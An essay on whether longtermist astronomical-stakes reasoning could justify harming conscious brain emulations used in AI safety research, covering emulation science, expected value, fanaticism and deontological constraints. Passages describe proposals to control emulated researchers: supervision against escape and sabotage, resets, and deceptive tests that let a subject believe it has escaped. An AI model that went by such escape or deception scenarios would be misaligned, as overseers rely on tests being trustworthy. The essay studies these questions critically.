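# Astronomical stakes and the justification of harm to emulated minds

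## Emulated research subjects and the argument from the stakes

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain, but such a model might be conscious. Researchers may still want to experiment on it, because some think emulations could help make advanced AI safe. The argument from astronomical stakes is one possible justification for such experiments, including cruel ones. According to this argument, humanity's future could contain so many lives that even a minute cut in the risk of losing it outweighs any limited harm, so harming the subjects is permissible.

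The idea about the future comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Longtermists most want to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Emulated subjects are a hard test for this way of thinking because a computer can run an emulation fast and in many copies, so the harm can also grow far beyond what an experimenter could do to biological people.

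### How close emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The distinction matters ethically because the main reason to suspect that an emulation is conscious is that it runs the same processes as a conscious brain. The report leaves questions of consciousness and ethics aside.

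Building an emulation requires recordings of neurons firing in a living brain, a wiring map that scientists make by slicing up a dead brain, and a computer model fitted to both. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, adds that the model must cover hormones, some cells other than neurons, and the way wiring changes with experience. No existing model includes all of these.

Brain emulation is furthest along in small animals. In September 2026, Google researchers Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". A wiring map also does not by itself reproduce a brain's activity. Schons describes a 2024 model that used the exact wiring of the fly brain and reproduced the activity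 behind feeding and grooming, but most of the virtual brain was silenced and the model did not reproduce flying or learning. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems says it has gone further and connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a sceptical article in The Verge, headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

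A model can match the size of a human brain without reproducing anyone's wiring. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, roughly the counts in a human brain. But they derived the structure from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show single connections, and their program regenerates synapses by computation instead of storing measured ones. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick argue that measurement, more than computing power, is the barrier to copying a particular person's brain. A 2024 project reconstructed about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Stanford researchers hope to build a digital twin of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, but The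 Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained in that way might turn out to be a simulation and not an emulation.

Most forecasts put human brain emulation in the 2040s or later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, places a functional twin of the human brain twenty years away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, interprets expert opinion as mid-2040s at the earliest, and adds that such dates usually refer to a few seconds of brain activity, not any useful length of time. Results from later in 2026 do little to bring the date forward, because they improve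 supercomputing and insect brain maps, while the data still missing is on human neurons.

### Why anyone would experiment on emulations

The best-known case for emulation as a safety measure concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon worries that a powerful AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most large rearrangements would kill us. Emulated people would be more familiar and would start with human values. Salamon expects emulated researchers to soon design AGI themselves, but they might do so more carefully because they would have more time. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than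 people, its lead would allow four thousand years of work on safety.

Salamon also mentions control as an advantage, since developers could test an emulation, restart it from a saved copy, test it again and fit it into a narrow role. She illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and concedes that moral objections might prevent such control. She is unsure whether emulation could arrive first, since better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

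In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) suggests that early emulations might be productive before they are sane. They might "loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs" whom developers had gradually altered to improve performance. A company or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to its competitors. Shulman proposes using the flawed emulations to produce trustworthy ones, under human supervisors who guard against escape and sabotage. Supervision would slow the work, but he still expects large gains in speed. In his abstract he weighs delay and security but doesn't discuss what the emulations would experience.

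The 2026 memo casts doubt on most of the benefits. Human emulations will probably arrive after AGI, too late to guide its design. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia's chips for AI data centres, and would run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would amount to twenty subjective years, not four thousand. An emulated person would not obviously be more trustworthy than an AI either, since small errors in modelling the chemistry of learning could leave the person "effectively drunk or insane". The memo argues that emulations would be useful mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development worldwide for long enough for emulation to mature. It puts the probability that emulations would be useful and such a halt is possible at 1%. On these admittedly crude guesses, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would cut existential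 risk by about three in a million.

That is a very small number, and somebody who thinks that the stakes are astronomical can live with it.

### What the harm could look like

Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine this kind of treatment in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. Their example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company, OpenMind, creates around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of the volunteers. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about a million more it becomes coherent.

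Then the company starts to align her goals with human values. Staff put her in virtual situations that pit her wishes against humanity's interests, and they let her believe that she has escaped to see what she does. When she chooses wrongly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. An automated process induces stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having those thoughts. The engineers also expose her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals remain stable. This stage lasts about 10 million years as Emma experiences them (subjective years), but a little under two years in real time. After a limited release, OpenMind runs about 10 billion more subjective years of tests on copies of her, and only then sells her without restrictions.

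Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in the story, including deleting whole copies, inflicting suffering, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They add that the list may be incomplete, because a mind so unlike ours might suffer in ways we cannot imagine. They do not offer Emma as a prediction, and her numbers depend on computing power far beyond today's. If emulations run at only five times human speed, the figure in the 2026 memo, then fitting 10 million subjective years into two calendar years would require a million emulations running in parallel, on roughly ten billion H100s. The memo's figure for the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2027 is a hundredth of that.

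The reader may also doubt that Emma feels anything. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) holds that the moral status of even animal emulations is uncertain, and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign a probability of 50% or more to an emulation like Emma being conscious and having moral interests. They think it is unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than 1% to its having interests comparable to an ordinary human's. Even at 1%, the 10 billion subjective years of testing would count as 100 million in expectation.

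Counted at full weight, 10 billion years is slightly more than all living humans together experience in one calendar year. That is a vast but finite amount of possible misery, and the argument from the stakes depends on its being finite.

### From a better outcome to permission

The argument relies on expected value to compare a certain harm with an uncertain gain. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. Suppose a health agency can afford one of two programmes. The first would certainly give five patients ten more years of life each, a total of 50 life-years. The second is a research project with a one-in-ten chance of finding a cure that would give a hundred people ten more years each. Its expected value is a tenth of 1,000 life-years, or 100.

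Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. A consequentialist who measures goodness in expected life-years will choose the research. If the research also injures its volunteers and shortens their lives by a total of 20 years, the consequentialist will still choose it, because it still leads by 80 life-years to 50. The sum is the same even though the researchers themselves cause the loss. The total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains altogether, also counts the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. If the cured patients go on to have children, the children's lives are added to the sum. One can be a consequentialist without accepting the total view, but much of the argument's strength depends on combining them, because nearly everyone who might live in the far future does not exist yet.

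Applied to emulated subjects, it runs as follows.

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, the future may hold an enormous amount of value.
2. Research that harms emulated subjects slightly raises the chance of avoiding one, by making advanced AI safer.
3. The harm to the subjects, however great, is finite.
4. So the expected gain from the research exceeds the harm.
5. So the researchers may inflict the harm.

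The fourth step does not follow just because the harm is finite, since a finite harm can be larger than a finite gain. Let *V* be the value of the future, *p* the increase in the chance of reaching it, and *H* the harm. The research's expected gain outweighs its harm only if *p* × *V* is greater than *H*. As an illustration, suppose Emma's 10 billion years of testing count as 10 billion life-years entirely lost, and *p* is the memo's three in a million, although its author calculated that figure for research funding and not for experiments like Emma's. *V* then has to exceed about 3.3 quadrillion life-years, and longtermists' estimates of the future often run far higher. The last step also requires that no side constraint stand in the way. A side constraint is a moral bar on certain acts, such as harming an innocent person, that holds even when the act would do more good.

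Different people hold different parts of this argument. Longtermists openly defend the claim about the future's value. Salamon and Shulman come close to the claim about research. Salamon thinks that emulation probably improves humanity's chances, and Shulman thinks that supervised, untrustworthy emulations would speed up the work. Neither argues that the benefit depends on making the subjects suffer or concludes that doing so would be permissible. Bradley and Saad describe the harm in the most detail, but they do so to argue against inflicting it.

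The conclusion appears in Bradley and Saad as an objection that they imagine OpenMind raising. The company might argue that hurting Emma is the lesser evil because otherwise less scrupulous rivals would get there first, humanity would run too great a risk of losing control to unsafe emulations, or the delay would do civilisation far more harm than Emma suffers. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction that combines claims from several authors, and none of the writers on emulation discussed here defends all of it.

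Bradley and Saad reply that many historical atrocities came from harming outsiders for the good of one's own group, and that we rightly set a very high bar for harming some people to possibly benefit others. A company that acts on the plea about rivals also gives those rivals the same excuse. Bradley and Saad also reject the defence that a happy life might make up for Emma's ordeal, because benefiting one person does not compensate another. A generous gift to a stranger, for example, does not repair a theft from you. This objection applies even more strongly to the argument from the stakes, since the people who gain may be born millions of years after the subjects have suffered.

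A defender of the argument could accept much of this. Bradley and Saad claim that the burden of proof for harming an emulation is heavy, not that such harm could never be justified in principle. If the value of the future is as large as longtermists suppose, the defender can reply that this is the rare case that meets the burden.

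## How an astronomical future outweighs any finite harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates of how much the future could hold, in 2003 and 2013. The 2003 estimate concerns how many lives humanity loses by not having settled space yet, while the light of the stars goes unused. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³ (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might build computers around a star that perform 10⁴² operations per second, while a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ emulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If an emulated life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

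He repeated the calculation without emulations. With 10 billion biological people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom argued from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays we can realistically affect last years or decades, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy the entire future. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the future in expectation, so if the future lasts a billion years, the cut is worth a delay of ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who think we should bring about as much well-being as possible, could reduce their theory to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

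In 2013 Bostrom estimated how many life-years the future could contain. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, a billion people living for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁸ life-years, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years. If biological humans settle the parts of the universe they can still reach, he puts the total at 10³⁴ life-years or more, equivalent to 10¹⁶ planets each supporting a billion people for a billion years. For emulated people his figure is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years. On his 2003 inputs, a star that powers 10²⁵ emulated people for five billion years yields 5 × 10³⁴ life-years, so reaching 10⁵⁴ would require about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars, two million times as many as he counted in the supercluster.

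Bostrom's most famous sentence about these numbers seems to contain a slip. He supposed that the figure of 10⁵⁴ life-years had only a 1% chance of being correct, and wrote that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But 10⁵⁴ life-years are 10⁵² lives of a hundred years, and 1% of that is 10⁵⁰. Multiplying by the risk reduction, 10⁻²⁰, gives 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he states. The slip understates his case, and his conclusion is the same either way. That is worrying, because if a factor of ten billion can go missing without changing the conclusion, other mistakes could go unnoticed too.

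Bostrom's 2013 figures describe how many lives the future could hold, which is more than we should expect it to hold. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), now the second chapter of Oxford University Press' *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Greaves and MacAskill weight possible futures by their probability. They list six, from 10¹⁴ lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵ if digital people settle the Milky Way. The largest future in such a list dominates the average. Even someone who is 99.99% sure that biological humans will never fill the galaxy must add at least 10³² lives to the expected total, because that future would contain 10³⁶. Pessimism has much less effect, since a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number.

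Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. For readers who distrust speculative scenarios, they also offer a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. On the restricted estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

### One programme, worked through

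Suppose that a company runs a safety programme on emulated subjects, inflicting 10¹⁰ subjective years of harm, as much as the final round of tests on Emma, and cutting existential risk by three in a million. Suppose also that a good year added elsewhere exactly balances a year of harm.

The three in a million figure comes from multiplying three guesses in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition. The first is a 0.3% chance that spending $100 million now would bring emulations in before a worldwide halt to AI development collapsed, when they would otherwise have come too late. The second is a 1% chance that the world halts AI development and that emulations are useful. The third is that, in that case, having emulations in time would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. The product is a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

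The memo gives the result as 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a footnote correctly converts this to a cut in risk of 0.003 percentage points for a billion dollars. A tenth of the money gives a tenth of the cut, which matches the figure above. But the footnote is misleading about what a billion dollars would buy, because elsewhere the memo projects steeply falling returns, with the full billion cutting the risk by only 0.05 basis points.

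The expected gain depends on whose lives count. The table converts Greaves and MacAskill's lives into life-years at a hundred years each.

| Whose lives count | Value at stake, in life-years | Expected gain, in life-years | Gain compared with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today, at 40 more years each | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | about 10⁶ | one ten-thousandth |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 times |
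| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹² | 300 times |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 30 billion times |
| Bostrom's emulated future | 10⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ times |

If only people alive today count, the programme is indefensible. Its expected benefit to each of them is about one hour of life. That barely outweighs the harm, and the result reverses if a year of Emma's experience is more than three times as bad as an ordinary year is good, which is easy to believe given that her keepers deceive, terrify and reset her. If we count a billion years of future life on Earth, her year would have to be more than 300 times as bad, a ratio some people would accept for torture. If we count 10⁵⁴ life-years, no such adjustment changes the result.

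With the largest figure, the harm also stops mattering when the company compares the programme with its alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate, conservatively in their view, that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending on AI safety and policy would cut existential risk by at least one in 100,000. Proportionally, $100 million would cut it by one in a million, with no tormented subjects. The harmful programme would cut it by two in a million more, which is worth 2 × 10⁴⁸ life-years if the future holds 10⁵⁴. If the harmless research were slightly more effective than the harmful programme, the company should choose it, but not because of the subjects' suffering. That suffering would change the choice only if the two programmes' effects on existential risk differed by less than one part in 10⁴⁴.

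Doubting that emulations matter morally does not rescue the programme in the last row of the table, because the 10⁵⁴ life-years there are also the lives of emulations. If there is only a 1% chance that emulations matter as humans do, which is Bradley and Saad's minimum, the expected harm falls to 10⁸ years and the expected future to 10⁵², so the ratio stays the same. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly count non-biological descendants of comparable moral status among the future people whose lives are at stake, and anyone who does the same has to count Emma too.

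### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation depends on the total view. On a "person-affecting" view, as Bostrom describes it, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, but there is no loss when possible people never come into being. Extinction is then bad mainly because it shortens the lives of those it kills. Bostrom assumed that each of the six billion people alive in 2003 would lose 40 years, and he judged this harm to be in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing existential risk is very important, but not the only thing that matters. The first row of the table applies the same reasoning to today's population. The emulated subjects would come into existence, so their suffering still counts on this view.

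Bostrom then recovered the astronomical numbers without appealing to people who don't yet exist. Some people alive today might survive, through medical advances, until humanity settles space, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%. They might then live for billions of subjective years. If each of today's 8 billion people has a 1% chance of a billion more good years, the value at stake is 8 × 10¹⁶ life-years. Three in a million of that is 2.4 × 10¹¹, or 24 times the harm to the subjects. The argument depends on life staying about as good for a person after a hundred million years as it was at the start, and Bostrom says only that it is "by no means clear" that the benefit must fall off sharply. This version also gives people a reason to hurry that the total view lacks, since anyone who dies before the technology arrives misses out.

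The argument can also avoid relying on the total view, because an AI catastrophe need not make the future population small. Greaves and MacAskill describe an AI, or a dictator with AI, that takes over permanently and settles space with a huge workforce, which could consist of conscious AIs. Preventing that would make future lives better, while the same number of beings would exist either way. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a reply to Greaves and MacAskill, they regard this version of the argument as robust across plausible views about the value of additional people. The size of the gain then depends on how much worse life would be under such a ruler, which is harder to estimate than the number of beings.

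The sum also gives a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 1%, a constant population of a billion people on Earth is worth at most 10¹¹ life-years, however long it lasts. The programme's expected gain then drops to 3 × 10⁵, and the harm is more than 30,000 times larger. But a single star running 10²⁵ emulated people is worth 10²⁷ life-years at the same rate when it starts running, so the expected gain would still exceed the harm if humanity finished building the computers within about 2,600 years. Bostrom is therefore right that his conclusion tolerates some discounting, but at 1% a year it depends on the emulated people, and distant galaxies would be reached too late to add much.

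A limit on value would be more effective. If no future, however large, could be worth more than 10¹⁵ good life-years, the programme's gain could not exceed 3 × 10⁹, less than a third of the harm. Bostrom considers a milder version, in which part of what makes a future good, such as its diversity, stops growing as the population grows. His conclusion stands as long as some significant part of value keeps growing with population. A defender of the subjects therefore has to make the much stronger claim that everything good about the future, including happiness, levels off.

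Finally, in this sum, a small chance of a huge gain counts the same as a certain gain equal to its average. A cautious company might refuse to run the programme, since the subjects' ordeal is certain and there is a 99.9997% chance that it prevents nothing. But caution can also favour the programme, because someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes for the world will want insurance against extinction, which the programme offers. Greaves and MacAskill draw a similar distinction for people who dislike unknown probabilities, between disliking uncertainty about one's own effect on the world and disliking uncertainty about the world's fate. They think the second is more appropriate for an altruist. If the same is true of risk, caution will not reliably protect the subjects.

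This argument assumes that future lives will be good on average. Bostrom considers the assumption modest, because people commonly think even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could make life at least tolerable. If future lives were bad on average, the same multiplication would count as heavily against preventing extinction as it now counts in favour.

### Whether high stakes make the harm permissible

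A company that accepted every number so far would know that the programme improves the world in expectation, but not yet that the programme is morally permissible. Bostrom did not claim that expected improvement makes an act permissible either. In 2013 he recommended that altruists maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he called this a rule of thumb at best and denied that it had absolute validity, because there are clearly other moral ends. He offered it as an aid to choosing priorities, which is different from permission to hurt people.

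In their "stakes-sensitivity argument", Greaves and MacAskill try to get from what is best to what we ought to do, in a way that will persuade people who are not consequentialists.

1. We ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and the sacrifice for ourselves is comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.
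3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option close to the best.

They support the first premise with familiar cases. Most people reject Kant's view that you should not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. High stakes can override rules and freedoms that are otherwise reasonable. For the second premise, they consider decisions such as where to give money and which career to choose. Supporting AI safety instead of bednets violates nobody's rights, and for most people in rich countries it does not require an extreme sacrifice.

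The company cannot use this argument to defend what it does to its subjects. The first premise applies only where there is no serious side constraint, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that torturing another person might be wrong whatever the stakes. They build a similar restriction into the claim about value, which compares the best near-term benefits with the far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm". This excludes a programme that inflicts ten billion years of suffering within a few years.

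In a footnote they ask whether their view could justify atrocities. For example, if the French Revolution had good long-term effects by spreading liberal democracy, would that justify the guillotine? They answer no, for two reasons. First, when constraints are this serious, it is much more plausible that they are absolute or nearly absolute, or at least that a better expected outcome is not enough to override them. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

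The second reason is useful, but it depends on the facts. Under it, the company should look for safety research that hurts nobody, and in most cases it would find some. But suppose no harmless research achieves quite as much. With 10⁵⁴ life-years at stake, a shortfall of one in a million is 10⁴⁸ life-years, so calling the harmless alternative "similar" is inconsistent with the way of counting that made the stakes astronomical.

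That leaves the nearly absolute prohibition. *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that moderate deontology lets even the most serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. (Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they do.) Suppose a moderate holds that harming an innocent person is permissible only if it does at least a thousand times as much good as harm. In the worked case, a billion years of life on Earth yields 300 times as much good as harm, so the moderate forbids the programme. Bostrom's emulated future yields 3 × 10³⁸ times as much, so the moderate has to permit it, and would still have to if the threshold were a trillion. A moderate who wants to protect the subjects has to explain why enormous numbers of possible lives should not count towards the threshold in the ordinary way.

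A stricter view avoids this problem. Kant thought that persons have dignity, a value that has no equivalent, and on that view no amount of future happiness could justify tormenting Emma. But the prohibition must then also hold in cases where most people would want an exception, such as when briefly hurting one person is the only way to save a city.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen challenges the idea that high stakes settle what we ought to do. He was responding to an earlier, 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument. As he states their argument, constraints tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, so we ought simply to do whatever is best. That version would be much more useful to OpenMind because it has no exception for serious side constraints.

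Mogensen's main counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think we should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers there are. But if each viewer's enjoyment adds a fixed amount of good, leaving him there does more good once there are enough viewers. If these people are right, doing what is best can be wrong, or at least not required, however high the stakes are.

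One could reply that rescuing Jones is the better outcome, however many viewers there are. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. It is better to spare a great many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, better still to spare a far larger number a pain slightly milder than that, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" is transitive, it is better to spare enough viewers their annoyance than to spare Jones his shocks.

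The same chain seems to show that we *ought* to abandon Jones, and Mogensen has to block it. He uses a puzzle about a train heading towards five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing them, rather than let it kill the five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it who would survive with a life barely worth living. If "ought to do this rather than that" were transitive, as "better than" is, it would follow that you ought to divert the train and kill someone rather than push that same person and leave them alive. But pushing would be better for that person and worse for nobody. So "ought" is not transitive, and a chain that shows what is best need not show what we ought to do.

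The emulated subjects are in a situation like Jones's, but worse in one way, because the researchers would give them the shocks, whereas the viewers only fail to rescue Jones. In advance, the programme offers each living person the equivalent of one hour, and each possible future person only a minute chance of being better off, so the benefits resemble those of the football match. But if the programme does prevent extinction, billions of people keep decades of life, which is not a trivial benefit. People who compare each individual's prospects before the outcome is known will side with the subjects, but those who compare what individuals end up with, and then allow for how unlikely the good outcome is, may not.

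Greaves and MacAskill think that refusing to add up small prospects leads to absurd results. During the Second World War, one more British soldier made almost no difference to any particular person's chances. Yet they think it is clear that people ought to do their part in at least some such cases, and that the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall. They also mention voting, protesting and cutting one's carbon emissions. In a footnote they concede that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. None involves harming identified people either, since the soldier, for example, takes the risk on himself. Heikkinen traces the conflict between strong longtermism and such refusals to the same principle about stakes, and advises longtermists to argue directly that refusing to add up benefits is a mistake instead of trying to accommodate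 people who refuse. Heikkinen also discusses a passage where Greaves and MacAskill seem to suggest that the refusal is too clearly mistaken to pose a problem.

Mogensen's other objection uses the non-identity problem. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people will exist. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived never exist, so nobody can complain of having been deprived. Mogensen thinks it plausible that our obligations depend on what we owe to particular people. In that case, improving the far future could be the best thing to do without being required. Greaves and MacAskill object that climate policy also changes who will be born, so the same argument would excuse governments from much of their duty to prevent climate change, which is clearly wrong. The argument doesn't help OpenMind in any case, because even though Emma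 would not have existed without the programme, ten billion years of misery are bad for whoever has to live through them.

The essay on stakes sensitivity tries to avoid the question of duty by arguing that a good person wants to act well and can have decisive reasons to do the most good, whether or not it is an obligation. This argument is persuasive about giving to charity, but it does little to justify harming emulated subjects, because the dispute is over whether good people may torment them for a good cause.

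Another objection is political. Shulman and Thornley, who share the longtermists' concern about catastrophes, hold in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the argument from the far future "overshoots". Applied consistently, it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny cuts in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending far more on prevention. From published estimates they calculate at least a 17% chance over the next century of a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills five billion people or more. For an average American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.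 They add that this spending would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

However, cost-benefit analysis protects emulated subjects only if it counts them. Three in a million of 8 billion people is 24,000 lives, so the $100 million programme would save a life for about $4,200. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000. A government that gave the subjects no weight could therefore approve the programme as cost-effective for people alive today, without considering the far future. If it counted the subjects, it would have to weigh ten billion years of suffering against about a million years of life.

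## Whether a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs a certain harm

The calculation above multiplies an enormous value by a small probability and treats the product like any other benefit. Fanaticism is the view that this is legitimate however tiny the probability, as long as the value is large enough. Bostrom used the word in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), and Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it formally as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a gamble yielding *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than receiving *v* for certain. Someone can take one long shot without being a fanatic, because fanaticism requires that a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero, even one in 10¹⁰⁰.

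This definition concerns a certain good, but it also applies to the certain harm the emulated subjects face, because only differences in value matter and any outcome can count as zero. If zero is the outcome in which the company harms the subjects and loses the future anyway, then sparing them is a certain good as large as the harm avoided. So if fanaticism is true, then for any finite harm and any probability above zero, some finite future is valuable enough to make the gamble better. The company then does more good in expectation by inflicting the harm for a chance at that future than by sparing the subjects.

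Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) adds a negative form of Fanaticism, in which a certain loss is better than a tiny chance of a large enough loss. As an example of a reasonable sacrifice, he describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy and skips her mother's birthday party to avoid possibly giving her grandfather COVID-19. Her choice may be right even though she has very probably disappointed her mother for nothing. The dispute is about whether such trade-offs have any limit.

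### Fifty thousand trades

The main argument for fanaticism starts from a series of trades that each look sensible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten happy years that works with probability 0.999, and you accept. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and after an hour you have made 50,000 trades.

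| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You die that night. Each trade made your expected number of years almost ten times larger, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop.

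Beckstead and Thomas generalise the story into a trilemma. Every theory about the value of gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless: for any finite good, however great, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite good such that that probability of getting it is better than the first good for certain.
- It is timid: in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight cut in its probability, and this stays true however strictly one defines "slight".
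- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. To prove the trilemma, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough prize always makes up for a slight cut in probability. We can start with a certain good, cut its probability slightly, raise the prize until the new gamble is better, and repeat. A finite number of cuts can reach any probability above zero. The probability can't get stuck above some threshold, because once it is close enough, one slight cut takes it to the threshold and another takes it below. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain good, so the theory is reckless.

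Anyone who wants to rule out every long-shot programme on emulated subjects must therefore accept timidity or non-transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside. Timidity has odd results. For some prize and starting probability, a timid theory will not recommend accepting a 0.1% cut in the probability to make the prize a trillion trillion times as large. If the theory puts an upper limit on value, this happens when the original prize is already close to the limit. If it ignores small probabilities, this happens when the cut makes the probability small enough to ignore.

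The same trilemma arises for years of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to believe there, because each additional year of bad life seems no less bad than the one before. A theory that avoids fanaticism by giving additional years less weight as the total grows could also treat most of Emma's ten billion years of tests as unimportant.

### Why Wilkinson accepts fanaticism

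Many people will choose timidity anyway, because fanaticism seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. These findings are a reason to distrust a feeling that small chances do not matter, but we cannot infer from them how much weight a chance of one in 10³⁰ should get.

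Wilkinson also considers an argument by the philosopher Bradley Monton. Maximising expected value works well if you repeat a gamble often enough, but people live only once, which is too short for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so what matters is the average over all of them. This reply is weak for research on existential risk, because the long-run argument needs many independent gambles and every safety programme bears on whether the same humanity survives.

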